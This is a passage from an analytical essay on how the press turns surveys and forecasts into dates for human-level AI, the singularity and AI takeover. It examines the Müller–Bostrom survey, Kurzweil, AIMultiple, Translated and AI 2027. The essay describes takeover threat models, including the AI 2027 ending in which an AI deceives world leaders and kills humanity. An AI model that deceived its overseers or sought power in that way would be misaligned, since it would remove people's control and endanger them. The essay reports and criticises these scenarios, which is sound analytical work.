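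YourTango's *Why Scientists Say Our World Will Be Unrecognizable By 2075* describes the survey much less accurately. Its writer, NyRee Ausler, refers to a 2013 survey of 550 AI researchers, but 550 is the number of people invited, and fewer than a third of them replied. She replaces HLMI with the technological singularity, a term that Müller and Bostrom deliberately kept out of the questionnaire. She writes that 10% of the researchers thought the singularity would happen by 2022 "but were clearly wrong", that half thought 2040 was the year, and that "no one surveyed thought it would happen after 2075".

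The last claim is wrong, because roughly half of the people who named a 90% year named one later than 2075. The remark about 2022 shows how reporting a probability as a share of people can make a forecast look refuted. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance expects it not to happen, so they aren't proved wrong when it doesn't.

An online encyclopaedia's article on AI takeover cites the survey in a footnote to a sentence about Stephen Hawking's view that superhuman AI is physically possible. The footnote quotes Müller and Bostrom's closing summary and keeps the words "with 90% probability". But an editor has cut their statement that the results "reveal a view among experts", so the quotation reads as a direct prediction that AI systems "will" reach human ability. The editor has also replaced "the experts" with "most of the AI experts responding to the surveys", a head count that Müller and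 Bostrom didn't provide.

### What went missing most often

Here are the survey details that six of the retellings kept. "Spread" means any sign of how much the respondents disagreed.

| | Probability | Condition | Definition | Spread | "Never" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookson's review | No | No | No | No | No |
| Big Think | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reason | No | No | No | No | No |
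| Metro | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Wait But Why, in Ogilvy | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| YourTango | No | No | No | No | No |

None of the six articles mentioned the spread or the "never" answers. The condition and the definition each appeared in one article, and the probability appeared in two. Six articles are too few to say much about journalism in general, but the pattern is consistent with busy writers relying on the abstract, which gives the median chances and nothing else from the table. To find the standard deviations and the number of "never" answers, a writer had to read the paper's results pages, and a reviewer of Bostrom's book had no particular reason to do that.

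Dropping the condition makes the forecast sound more certain than it was, though nobody can work out from the survey by how much. Dropping the "never" answers makes the median date about 25 years too early. Turning the probability into a share of people makes it look as if 90% of respondents were nearly sure of 2075, when about 42% were.

Müller and Bostrom's paper appeared on a preprint server on 9 August 2025, more than twelve years after the respondents completed the survey. Its abstract retains the nine in ten chance by 2075, and new readers are still likely to start there.

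## What else do newspapers turn into a date?

Journalists take the dates in AI headlines from surveys, but also from a single famous forecaster, from lists that pool other people's forecasts, and from companies that extend a trend until it reaches some threshold.

### Ray Kurzweil's two dates

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who became a director of engineering at Google, forecasts human-level AI by 2029. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a critique of such forecasts, quotes him as saying that an AI will "pass a valid Turing test" by then. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if it convinces the judge that it is human. Kurzweil also forecasts the singularity in 2045, when humans will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines.

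Other accounts of 2045 differ. The version he gave Live Science involves no merging and puts computers billions of times ahead of "unaided human intelligence." In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, computer intelligence will exceed that of all humanity by a billion times. If "unaided human intelligence" means one person's, the two claims differ by a factor of several billion, because there are several billion people.

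Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) bases both dates on the price of computing, which he expected to keep falling exponentially. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by about 2020. He allowed most of another decade for the software, which gives 2029. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s, as much as ten billion brains perform. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, the machines bought in one year would have a billion times that capacity. So Scientific American's version is the one that matches the book.

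This is a forecast of computing power, and it needs a further assumption to say anything about intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom AI Myths quotes at length, thinks the assumption is false. He compares it to expecting a factory to turn out more goods because someone has made the conveyor belt run faster. I.e. if something else is the bottleneck, more computing won't help much. The objection hits 2045 harder than 2029. A machine either fools the judges or it doesn't, but nobody has explained how to measure a billion-fold increase in intelligence. (AI Myths also objects to the Turing test, since a machine that passes might be good at deceiving judges and little else.)

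Kurzweil also lists milestones from the formation of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA, with shorter and shorter gaps between them. Their dates fit a simple curve that rises to infinity around 2029. A list of past events can produce a future date in this way because shrinking gaps can have a finite total. If the gaps are 32, 16, 8 and 4 years and keep halving, they never add up to more than 64 years, so the whole series has to end within 64 years of the first milestone. But the result depends on who picks the milestones. People remember recent events better than ancient ones, so almost any list of important events will look crowded towards the end.

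Around 2013, Kurzweil told Live Science that the consensus of AI scientists had come "much closer to my view". In later remarks on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalls that thirty years before 2029, he was the only person who expected human-level AI by that year. He adds that some people now expect it sooner.

Some people agree with Kurzweil, but the consensus is harder to establish. The Live Science article quotes Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, who saw no sign that a singularity was close. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, who answered at about the same time, gave a median year of 2040 for even odds, and large surveys since then have mostly put even odds in the 2040s or later. Kurzweil's date has more support for the event he actually named, an AI passing a Turing test. *AGI/Singularity*, Dilmegani's running list of AI forecasts, reports that as of August 2026,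 about 180 people on the forecasting site Metaculus expected an AI to pass a long, adversarial Turing test in 2029. More than 1,100 people on Manifold, a prediction market, gave 2034 for a similar test.

### An "exact date" from 8,590 predictions

BB.LV's *Humans Will No Longer Be the Most Intelligent Beings on Earth* (2025), an article on a Latvian news site, says that scientists have "named the exact date when technology will surpass human intelligence", but it gives no exact date. It reports 2026 as the view of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, "around 2040" as the general consensus, and "about 20 years" as the view of most experts. It also says that some experts think the singularity could come in three months. This is presumably Amodei's 2026 again, since the article appeared on 11 October, less than three months before the new year.

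BB.LV took the story from another outlet, Focus, which credited the Daily Mail. The original is a web page by Cem Dilmegani, principal analyst at the technology research firm AIMultiple. Dilmegani, in *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, the edition of May 2025, arrives at 8,590 predictions by adding up three groups:

| | Predictions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| People in surveys of AI researchers | 5,288 | 61.6% |
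| Participants in four Metaculus questions | 3,290 | 38.3% |
| Individual entrepreneurs and researchers | 12 | 0.1% |

Many of these aren't separate predictions, and some aren't predictions at all. Dilmegani credits the 2012–13 survey with 550 participants, although only 170 people replied. He also includes a panel of 475 respondents who, as he notes, weren't asked for a date. The Metaculus figure adds up the participants in four questions, so someone who answered all four counts four times. Those questions were about different events, with forecasts ranging from 2026 to 2035.

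If Dilmegani had averaged all the predictions into one year, the biggest groups would have decided it. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers makes up about a third of the total, and the Metaculus participants make up more than a third. The twelve individuals, who include Amodei and Elon Musk, would hardly have changed the result.

In his February 2026 edition, *AGI/Singularity*, Dilmegani sorts the forecasts into surveys, markets and individuals, and takes a weighted average for each year within each category. A big survey can therefore outweigh only other surveys from the same year, and there is no pooled date for the press to report. The dates that reached the headlines came from the individuals, whose forecasts are the earliest on the page.

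Even the averages are hard to interpret, because the page treats AGI and the singularity as one event and combines questions with different thresholds. The expected year on its chart went from 2045 in 2012 to 2068 in 2018, but the 2012 question was about machines that do most professions as well as a typical human, while the 2018 question was about machines that do 99% of paid tasks at least as well as an average human. The second is a harder test, so the date could have moved by decades without anybody changing their mind. That is a simpler explanation than the one Sıla Ermut, Dilmegani's co-author, gave when a reader asked about the change. Ermut inferred that researchers had come to appreciate how hard general intelligence is.

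The individual entries are unreliable too. Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, appears with the year 2040. In 2021 a reader pointed out that Winston had been joking about people who always say "20 years", and had offered that figure only as an answer "with a knife at my throat". Dilmegani replied that he should have read the source more carefully, but the entry is still 2040. Kurzweil's entry was 2032 in May 2025 and 2045 in November 2026, neither of which is his date for human-level AI.

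The retellings introduced further errors. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* takes the year in its headline from Amodei alone. The article says that the 2023 survey "suggested AGI will be achieved by 2040 at the latest", but the survey had found a 50% chance by 2047. Dilmegani had the year wrong at the time (he later corrected it), and Live Science then presented a 50% chance as a latest date. The article also reports a 50% probability that human-level AI arrives "between 2040 and 2061". In Dilmegani's text, those are the earliest and latest years by which the different surveys gave a 50% chance. A survey at the early end gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2040, which is very different from a 50% chance of arrival between 2040 and 2061.

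*AGI Predicted Dates*, a later list, includes the pooled list as an entry, "AI Multiple (Survey of 8,590 predictions)". It also has separate entries for Amodei, Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, who are all among AIMultiple's twelve individuals, so anyone who averages the later list counts them twice.

By November 2026 the page covered 10,000 predictions, and its short answer was that AGI would arrive between the late 2020s and early 2030s. A few paragraphs down, it says that in most surveys the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving falls between 2047 and 2061. It also reports that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong competition record, gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164.

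### From editing time to the singularity

In December 2022 the Italian company Translated announced that it had measured how fast AI was approaching the singularity. Its measure, Time to Edit, is the time a professional translator spends checking and correcting a machine translation, divided by the number of words. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* describes more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers.

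According to The Next Web (2023), the average time taken to check each word of a machine's translation had fallen in nearly a straight line, from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023, and would reach 1 second in around five years. At that point, a top professional would take no longer to check a machine's translation than to check a colleague's that needed no changes. The company Translated calls this point the singularity.

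A fall of 1.5 seconds in about eight years is 0.19 seconds a year, so the remaining one-second fall takes a little over five years, which gives 2028. But the same line reaches zero around 2033, when translators would need no time to check text, and then goes negative. The line therefore has to bend somewhere, and the forecast date depends on where it bends.

Two other curves through the same two points show how much this matters. If editing time falls by a constant percentage each year, it reaches one second a word around 2033. If the gap between editing time and one second shrinks by a constant percentage each year, editing still takes 1.25 seconds a word in 2035 and never reaches one. Halfway through the eight years of data, the three curves are within 0.2 seconds of each other.

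Logrus Global's *The path to signularity is not linear* makes a similar objection. Logrus, another language company, argues that progress must slow down because each halving of the error rate takes exponentially more resources. In its own experiment, going from a translation model with 7.6 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to one with 4.7 billion raised a quality score only from 0.49 to 0.60. Translated already allows for this in explaining its straight line, suggesting that computing power and data grew, and algorithms improved, fast enough to meet the rising need. The two companies disagree about whether those gains will continue, and past editing times can't show which company is right.

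Translated was also selective about its data, though it is open about how. It kept only translations into six European languages for which machine translation already worked well. It dropped sentences that took more than ten seconds a word and sentences that needed no edits. Dropping sentences that needed no edits is odd in a forecast of perfect translation, because as the machine improves, more of its perfect sentences are left out of the average.

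Even if the date is right, it is a date for translation, and applying it to general intelligence takes another argument. Translated argues that a machine needs an accurate model of reality to translate well, and says that many AI researchers (it names none) consider translation the closest thing to AGI.

Translation does sometimes require understanding. To translate "The suitcase didn't fit in the boot because it was too small" into French, the translator must work out that "it" means the boot, because the French words for "suitcase" and "boot" have different genders and the pronoun has to match. But Time to Edit is an average over huge numbers of mostly routine sentences, so a machine could get it down to one second and still fail on the few that need understanding. A machine could also translate every sentence perfectly and still be unable to do other work, such as running a shop.

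The company described its claim inconsistently. In a press release of 20 December 2022, Translated (2022) defined the singularity as the point at which AI equals human intelligence. On its website a day later, Translated (2022) wrote of reaching "the singularity in translation", a much smaller claim. In its longer account of the data, the company even assures translators that "Machines won't ever replace humans."

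Reporters noticed the gap but ran the story anyway. Futurism repeated a date "within seven years", but called it a bold conclusion for a company that was mainly looking at one number. PC Gamer's headline, *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence*, goes well beyond anything Translated predicted, but the writer later doubts that better language models are a guide to when a singularity will come.

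### Headlines and the articles under them

The word "singularity" refers to a different event in almost every story, which is part of the trouble. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) uses it for the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and reports that leading AI executives think that moment has come.

| | What "singularity" means | When |
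|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | People merge with machines and multiply their intelligence a billion-fold | 2045 |
| Dilmegani | Another name for AGI | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Translated | Checking a machine's translation takes no longer than checking a flawless human one | About 2028 |
| Axios | Machines begin to accelerate their own evolution | Now |

Someone who read all four stories could easily think that the singularity keeps getting closer, when the articles are about four different things.

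The headlines also tend to be firmer than the articles. Live Science's older headline says robots "will" overtake humans by 2100, "Experts Say", but the text says nearly every computer scientist has a different prediction. BB.LV promises an exact date, then says opinions vary widely. Discover's *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human*, however, states the uncertainty in the headline. These few articles were picked because they discuss dates, so they are weak evidence about AI journalism as a whole.

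In all three cases, the date began with someone who had a reason to want attention. Kurzweil had a book, Translated sells translations, and AIMultiple invites people who cite its page to use a version that keeps the link back. Dilmegani himself says that AI entrepreneurs give earlier dates than researchers, and that this is expected because they benefit from interest in AI. Axios makes clear whose word it is taking with the phrase "If these moguls are right". The dates may still be right, since people who build AI systems may well know things that outsiders don't, but these incentives are a good reason to look for a forecast from someone with less at stake.

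### Bengio's objection

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, complained about such headlines after the Montreal newspaper La Presse ran an article on superintelligence in January 2022. He objected to its claims that AI "could surpass the human brain by 2029" and would be a billion times smarter than the brain by mid-century. The two dates look very much like Kurzweil's, although the article was about Mo Gawdat, a former Google manager.

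Bengio argues in *Superintelligence* that there is "no scientific basis for making such predictions". Research can stall for decades, as physics has on unifying the fundamental forces, or leap ahead after a breakthrough, as AI did with deep learning, and nobody knows in advance which will happen. He concludes that the more precise a prediction seems, the more wary of it we should be, and compares announcing the exact date of superintelligence to Nostradamus.

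Bengio is confident that it will be possible to build AI smarter than people, though he doubts that it could be *wildly* smarter. He objects to putting a year on it. That objection is strong against a headline like "by 2029", but weaker against a forecast like Samotsvety's, which spreads its probability over more than a century and so leaves room for both stagnation and breakthroughs.

There is also a case for printing dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey that the BBC, The Economist and many others covered, argues that public policy can't adapt to advances in AI unless people get better at anticipating them. Bengio, by contrast, argues that governments should start regulating the technology right away because we don't know how fast it will come.

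He is probably right about regulation, since laws take years to pass and some of the harms he lists already exist. But other decisions depend on timing. An 18-year-old considering training as a translator can't prepare equally for 2030 and 2080. If newspapers never mention dates, she will probably assume that the job will stay much as it is, which is also a forecast, but one nobody has examined. A sentence like one in the Discover article would be more useful to her. It says that many researchers see "at least a 50 percent chance" that some people alive today will live to see a singularity. This gives her a rough period rather than a year, along with a probability and the people who hold the view.

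## What do dates for an AI takeover rest on?

Some headline writers go further than arrival and give a year in which machines will take power. A date like that needs everything an arrival date needs, plus several more steps. On the route most people have in mind, there are four:

1. People build human-level AI.
2. Human-level AI leads to superintelligence.
3. Some superintelligent systems try to get power that nobody meant to give them.
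4. They succeed, even though people try to stop them.

Each step needs a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened, and each step takes time. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 90% chance by 2075 and gives the next three steps 75%, 40% and 50%. Multiplying the four gives a 13.5% chance of a takeover, and part of that falls after 2075 because the later steps may take decades. Even if she were certain of human-level AI, the chance would be only 15%. She therefore thinks a takeover will probably never happen, and there is no year by which she gives it a 50% chance. A reporter who wants a takeover date from her can only use her date for human-level AI, which is the first of the four steps.

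### What Müller and Bostrom asked about the later steps

After the question that produced 2075, Müller and Bostrom asked two more, both assuming that HLMI "will at some point exist". The first was how soon superintelligence would follow. The second was what the overall impact on humanity would be "in the long run", and respondents divided 100% probability among five options, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

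| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years (median) | Superintelligence within 30 years (median) | "Extremely bad" (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| All | 10% | 75% | 18% |

The pooled 75% is higher than the median in three of the four groups because so many answers came from the AGI conferences. The most-cited researchers gave superintelligence within thirty years a 50% chance, and they thought catastrophe was a third as likely as the AGI group did. Respondents as a whole gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 52%.

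Müller and Bostrom didn't ask when machines would take power, or whether they would. (Donald Michie had asked computer scientists about a "takeover" in 1972, but also without a date.)

### Why 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.18 is not the chance of a takeover

The survey's figures are a 90% chance of HLMI by 2075, a 75% chance of superintelligence after that, and an 18% chance that it ends in catastrophe. Their product, about 12%, is not the experts' estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, for several reasons.

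The 18% is conditional on HLMI existing, but not on superintelligence following it. Respondents' answers therefore already allow for the chance that superintelligence never comes, and multiplying by 0.75 counts that chance twice. For example, a respondent who thinks that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, and that it has a 75% chance of ever following HLMI, would answer 18% if she put the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence at 24% (0.75 × 0.24 = 0.18). Müller and Bostrom made this mistake easier to make by reporting the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence".

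The calculation also mixes two medians with a mean. Using means throughout wouldn't make it reliable, because the product of a group's averages usually differs from the average of its members' products. Suppose Ines gives superintelligence a 90% chance and catastrophe a 40% chance if it comes, while Jon gives 20% and 0%. Ines's overall chance of catastrophe is then 36% and Jon's is 0%, for an average of 18%. Multiplying their average answers, 55% and 20%, gives 11%.

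Something like this probably happened in the survey, since the AGI group had the earliest 90% year, the most confidence in superintelligence and the most fear of catastrophe. The same flawed calculation gives 19% for the AGI group and less than 4% for the TOP100. Neither figure means much, but the gap between them shows how poorly the 12% represents the respondents.

An "extremely bad" outcome is also different from a takeover. If people used obedient machines to fight a war that ended civilisation, a respondent would presumably count that as an existential catastrophe, even though the machines had not taken over. Another respondent might expect machines to take over and rule kindly, and so rate the outcome "extremely good".

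Finally, the product doesn't give a date for a takeover, because thirty years after 2075 is 2105 and "in the long run" has no end date. Anyone who wants a takeover date from a survey has to ask each respondent for one.

### Robots that rule the world by 2060

A writer can imply a date for an AI takeover by putting a takeover scene next to a forecast of when machines will surpass human intelligence. Big Think did this with Bostrom's nerve gas scene and the year 2075.

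Gorton (2014) wrote in *By 2045, humans might lose out to machines as 'top species'*, an article in the magazine *Dazed* about the physicist Louis Del Monte and his new book, that robots, not humans, would be running the world in thirty years. Del Monte gives no year for this in any of the article's quotations. He expects the singularity "in the time frame most experts predict", if current trends continue without legislation, and he expects machines to be the top species from then on. The takeover date therefore rests on other people's forecasts of the singularity, and on the assumption that machines will take charge as soon as they surpass human intelligence.

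Four years later, Dazed ran another such article, *Robots will outnumber humans and be emotionally intelligent by 2048* (Cafolla, 2018). It reported a forecast by the futurologist Ian Pearson and had a subheading about the "robopocalypse". Pearson estimated that there were about 57 million robots and expected production to grow by 20% a year. If the number of robots grew at that rate, it would reach 9.4 billion in 28 years, close to his date. But chickens outnumber people by about three to one without being in control, so a count of machines doesn't show that they will take over.

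The Sun claimed in July 2022 that robots would rule the world by 2060. According to Fudzilla's *Robots will rule the world by 2060* (2022), a mocking report on a technology news site, the claim came from a survey of 2,000 British people by the software firm Qlik. The respondents predicted that robots would rule "by the 2060s", with humans as their servants, so the headline's date was up to nine years earlier than theirs. Sixty per cent called robots dangerous, and 86% said that robots must be "properly supervised".

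A poll of 2,000 people can measure public opinion quite accurately, so those two percentages may well reflect what the British thought of robots. But the year is a guess by people with no special knowledge of the subject, and a larger sample wouldn't improve it.

Companies had long been running polls like this. *Survey reveals that many believe that the robots are coming!* (2003), an item in the journal Industrial Robot, describes a survey of 700 people by Radica UK, which distributed a toy robot called Pino. More than one in five respondents believed that robots would one day take over the world.

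### AI 2027

The best-known recent takeover story is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario with five research appendices. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, each of which helps to build the next. Agent-1, finished in late 2025, is very good at helping with AI research. By September 2027 the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. The next system, Agent-5, is superintelligent.

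In one of the story's two endings, the AI deceives the world's leaders and later kills everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres. By 2035, human-like creatures bred by the AI sit in offices and approve of whatever it does.

*AI 2027* laid out every step, unlike the Sun. None of its authors had 2027 as their median forecast, as titotal (2025) points out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. They described it as the most likely year, according to *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news report by Antena 3.

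The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Suppose someone gives an event these chances:

| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 16% | 21% |
| 2028 | 14% | 35% |
| 2029 | 11% | 46% |
| 2030 | 9% | 55% |

She thinks no single year is more likely than 2027, but she gives the event only a 21% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030, a spread that a title like *AI 2027* can't convey.

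### Two critics

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, examined only the forecast for the scenario's first big milestone, the "superhuman coder". This is an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. One of the authors' two methods used time horizons, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that an AI succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The authors started from 15 minutes in 2025 and asked when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. One of them, Eli Lifland, required ten years, and a colleague required six weeks.

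The forecast gave roughly 40% probability to a curve on which the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. As with Kurzweil's list of milestones, the shrinking gaps add up to a finite total. After n doublings, 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months have passed, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, and the horizon reaches infinity before the end of 2029.

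On this curve, the inputs have little effect on the date. Counting 2,000 working hours to a year, getting from 15 minutes to six weeks takes about 29 months, and getting to ten years takes about 37. A threshold eighty times as high therefore adds only eight months, whereas it would add more than two years if the doubling time were a constant 4.5 months. When a Reddit user changed the starting value in the forecast's simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

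titotal accepts that such a curve could work as an approximation over a few years, but found no good evidence for choosing it. This is a strong objection to the early dates in that part of the model. It's no objection to the idea that progress could speed up, which many other curves would also describe.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He disagreed with titotal about method but accepted some of the points, and his updated model treats the 10% as uncertain. He also agreed to drop one argument for the curve, that companies now release models sooner after training them. As titotal showed, a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, so it counts against the curve.

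In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He complained that *AI 2027* never explains how each Agent gets so much better than the last and gives no probabilities for the steps. If the story needs eight independent things to happen and each has a 5% chance, as he supposed, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

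His complaint about missing probabilities is fair, but his own figures are arbitrary, and the result depends almost entirely on them. With 50% for each step, the result is 0.4%, and with 80% it is 17%. The steps also aren't independent, since superintelligence is much more likely in a world that already has superhuman AI researchers. And a tiny probability for one detailed story tells us little about the chance of a takeover, which could happen in many other ways.

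Marcus is more convincing on timing. He thought reliable agents that truly advance AI research were unlikely by the end of 2025, and a delay in any early step delays all the later ones. The authors' later grading of that year largely supports his view, since they found that AI helped a good deal with coding but less with the rest of AI research.

### "The end comes later"

In January 2026 several news sites relayed a Guardian article about the group's newer forecast. The Romanian headline says the end will come later. In Bulgarian, Dnes.bg ran *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* ("AI's destruction of humanity is postponed"), and the Croatian site tportal phrased the same claim as a question in *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*. Another Croatian piece, Bug's *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, reports that Kokotajlo predicted AI would destroy humanity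 by 2027 and then changed his mind.

He had not predicted that. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and AI research in 2027 and kills humans in the 2030s. Antena 3 dates the killing to the mid-2030s, while tportal and Dnes.bg date it to the middle of 2030. The earlier date fits the scenario better, because the Earth has already been transformed by 2035. As most of these articles themselves report, the new forecast put superintelligence in 2034 and gave no date for human extinction, so nobody had postponed the end of humanity.

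The reporters also erred in comparing the scenario's 2027 date with a newer median forecast. Much of the apparent delay already existed when the scenario was published. Kokotajlo wrote that the team's timelines were longer than 2027 at that point and had since become "a bit" longer.

The articles also attributed to Kokotajlo the view that AI would probably write code on its own in the early 2030s, which was closer to Lifland's median than to his own of late 2029. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of "substantial errors" in the coverage. To reduce confusion, the group now shows Kokotajlo's settings by default in its public model instead of Lifland's.

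### How fast reality has moved

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the group's own scenario with actual events. It gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 100% means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and the overall pace was about 65%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

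The overall score depends on the averaging method. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, so the authors averaged by category. The weakest category, at 17%, was how much AI speeds up AI research. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts explains that this score mostly reflects a change of mind about how much AI was helping in the first place.

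In the story, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026, they put the pace at closer to 75% of the story's.

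These grades cover the early part of the story. Revenue, test scores and data centres can grow on schedule without any AI system seeking power, let alone gaining it. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes an independent tracker with a separate "Not Yet Testable" status, which fits steps three and four.

### Back to 2027

The group's forecasts soon changed direction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier, mainly because AI systems' time horizons were doubling faster than the group had thought. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier again. The big change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows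 progress.

| Median for | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Before the November update | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A harder milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which a company has when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

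Most of the November change rests on one report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That put this category, which had lowered their grades in February, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the chance of this had been less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's version of their model.

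METR's range was wide, though, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. METR also published in a hurry and warned that its modelling might contain errors. Its methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, so a reader who trusts the METR figure still has more than a year of uncertainty about when the researcher will arrive, before accounting for any of the later steps.

Some people now talked about dates for the later steps. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Lifland as "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. thezvi also reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, saw a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months. These are much closer to real takeover dates than anything in the 2012–13 survey, but neither, as quoted, includes a probability.

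The dates may not all describe the same event either. An OpenAI employee complained in the same discussion that some people use "no longer in control" to mean human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. thezvi distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer matter, from a visible takeover and from everyone's death. Years could pass between these events. He thinks humanity could pass the point of no return during 2027, but probably won't.

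## Do surveys of AI researchers agree on a date?

The surveys below agree only roughly. The year by which human-level AI is 50% likely ranges from 2040 to 2074, and the year by which it is 90% likely ranges from 2075 to 2288. The table includes the main surveys from AI Impacts' list, which stops at 2023, and two newer ones. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Asked in | Who answered | Response rate | Event | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
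|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | People at AI@50, a conference | — | Computers simulate every aspect of human intelligence | — | (after 2056) | — |
| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | — | AI passes the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | 41% | Machines can replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
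| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | 31% | Machines do most professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2016 | 352 machine learning authors | 21% | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2025 | 2061 | — |
| 2018 | 164 people at three AI conferences | — | Machines do 99% of paid tasks | 2046 | 2074 | 2117 |
| 2019 | 296 machine learning authors | 20% | Machines do over 90% of paid tasks | 2034 | 2060 | 2107 |
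| 2022 | 461 machine learning authors | 17% | Same as 2016 | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
| 2023 | 1,714 AI authors | 15% | Same as 2016 | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |
| 2024 | AI researchers | — | Same as 2016 | — | 2042 | — |
| 2026 | Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | — | AI on sale does nearly all non-physical professional work | — | 2050, if before 2100 | After 2100 |

The AI@50 date is in brackets because people there picked a date without giving it a probability. The 2018 row shows the survey reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), by Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

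The year 2075 had already appeared in 2009, when Seth Baum and colleagues polled people at a conference on artificial general intelligence. Their respondents gave 2075 as the 90% year for an AI that passes the Turing test and 2100 for one that does Nobel-quality research. No later survey of AI researchers in the table has reproduced 2075, and the earliest 90% year among them is 2107.

Another poll from around the same time gave a much later date. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported an informal poll taken at a conference in Oxford less than two years before Bostrom and Müller sent out their form. The median 90% year was 2150, excluding the five respondents, out of 35, who never reached 90%. Counting those five as later than any year would put the median between 2150 and 2250. The sample was small and self-selected, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the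 results with "a large grain of salt".

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. At least half of the experts therefore give it 80% or less, so the panel's median estimate of the year by which AGI has a 90% chance of arriving must be 2100 or later.

### Medians and averaged curves

A good part of the disagreement about the 90% year comes from arithmetic. Müller and Bostrom reported the median 90% year, while Grace and colleagues read theirs off the average of the curves they had fitted to people's answers. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to the event by year t, the averaged curve for n people is

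F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the group's 90% year is the first year in which F̄(t) is at least 0.9.

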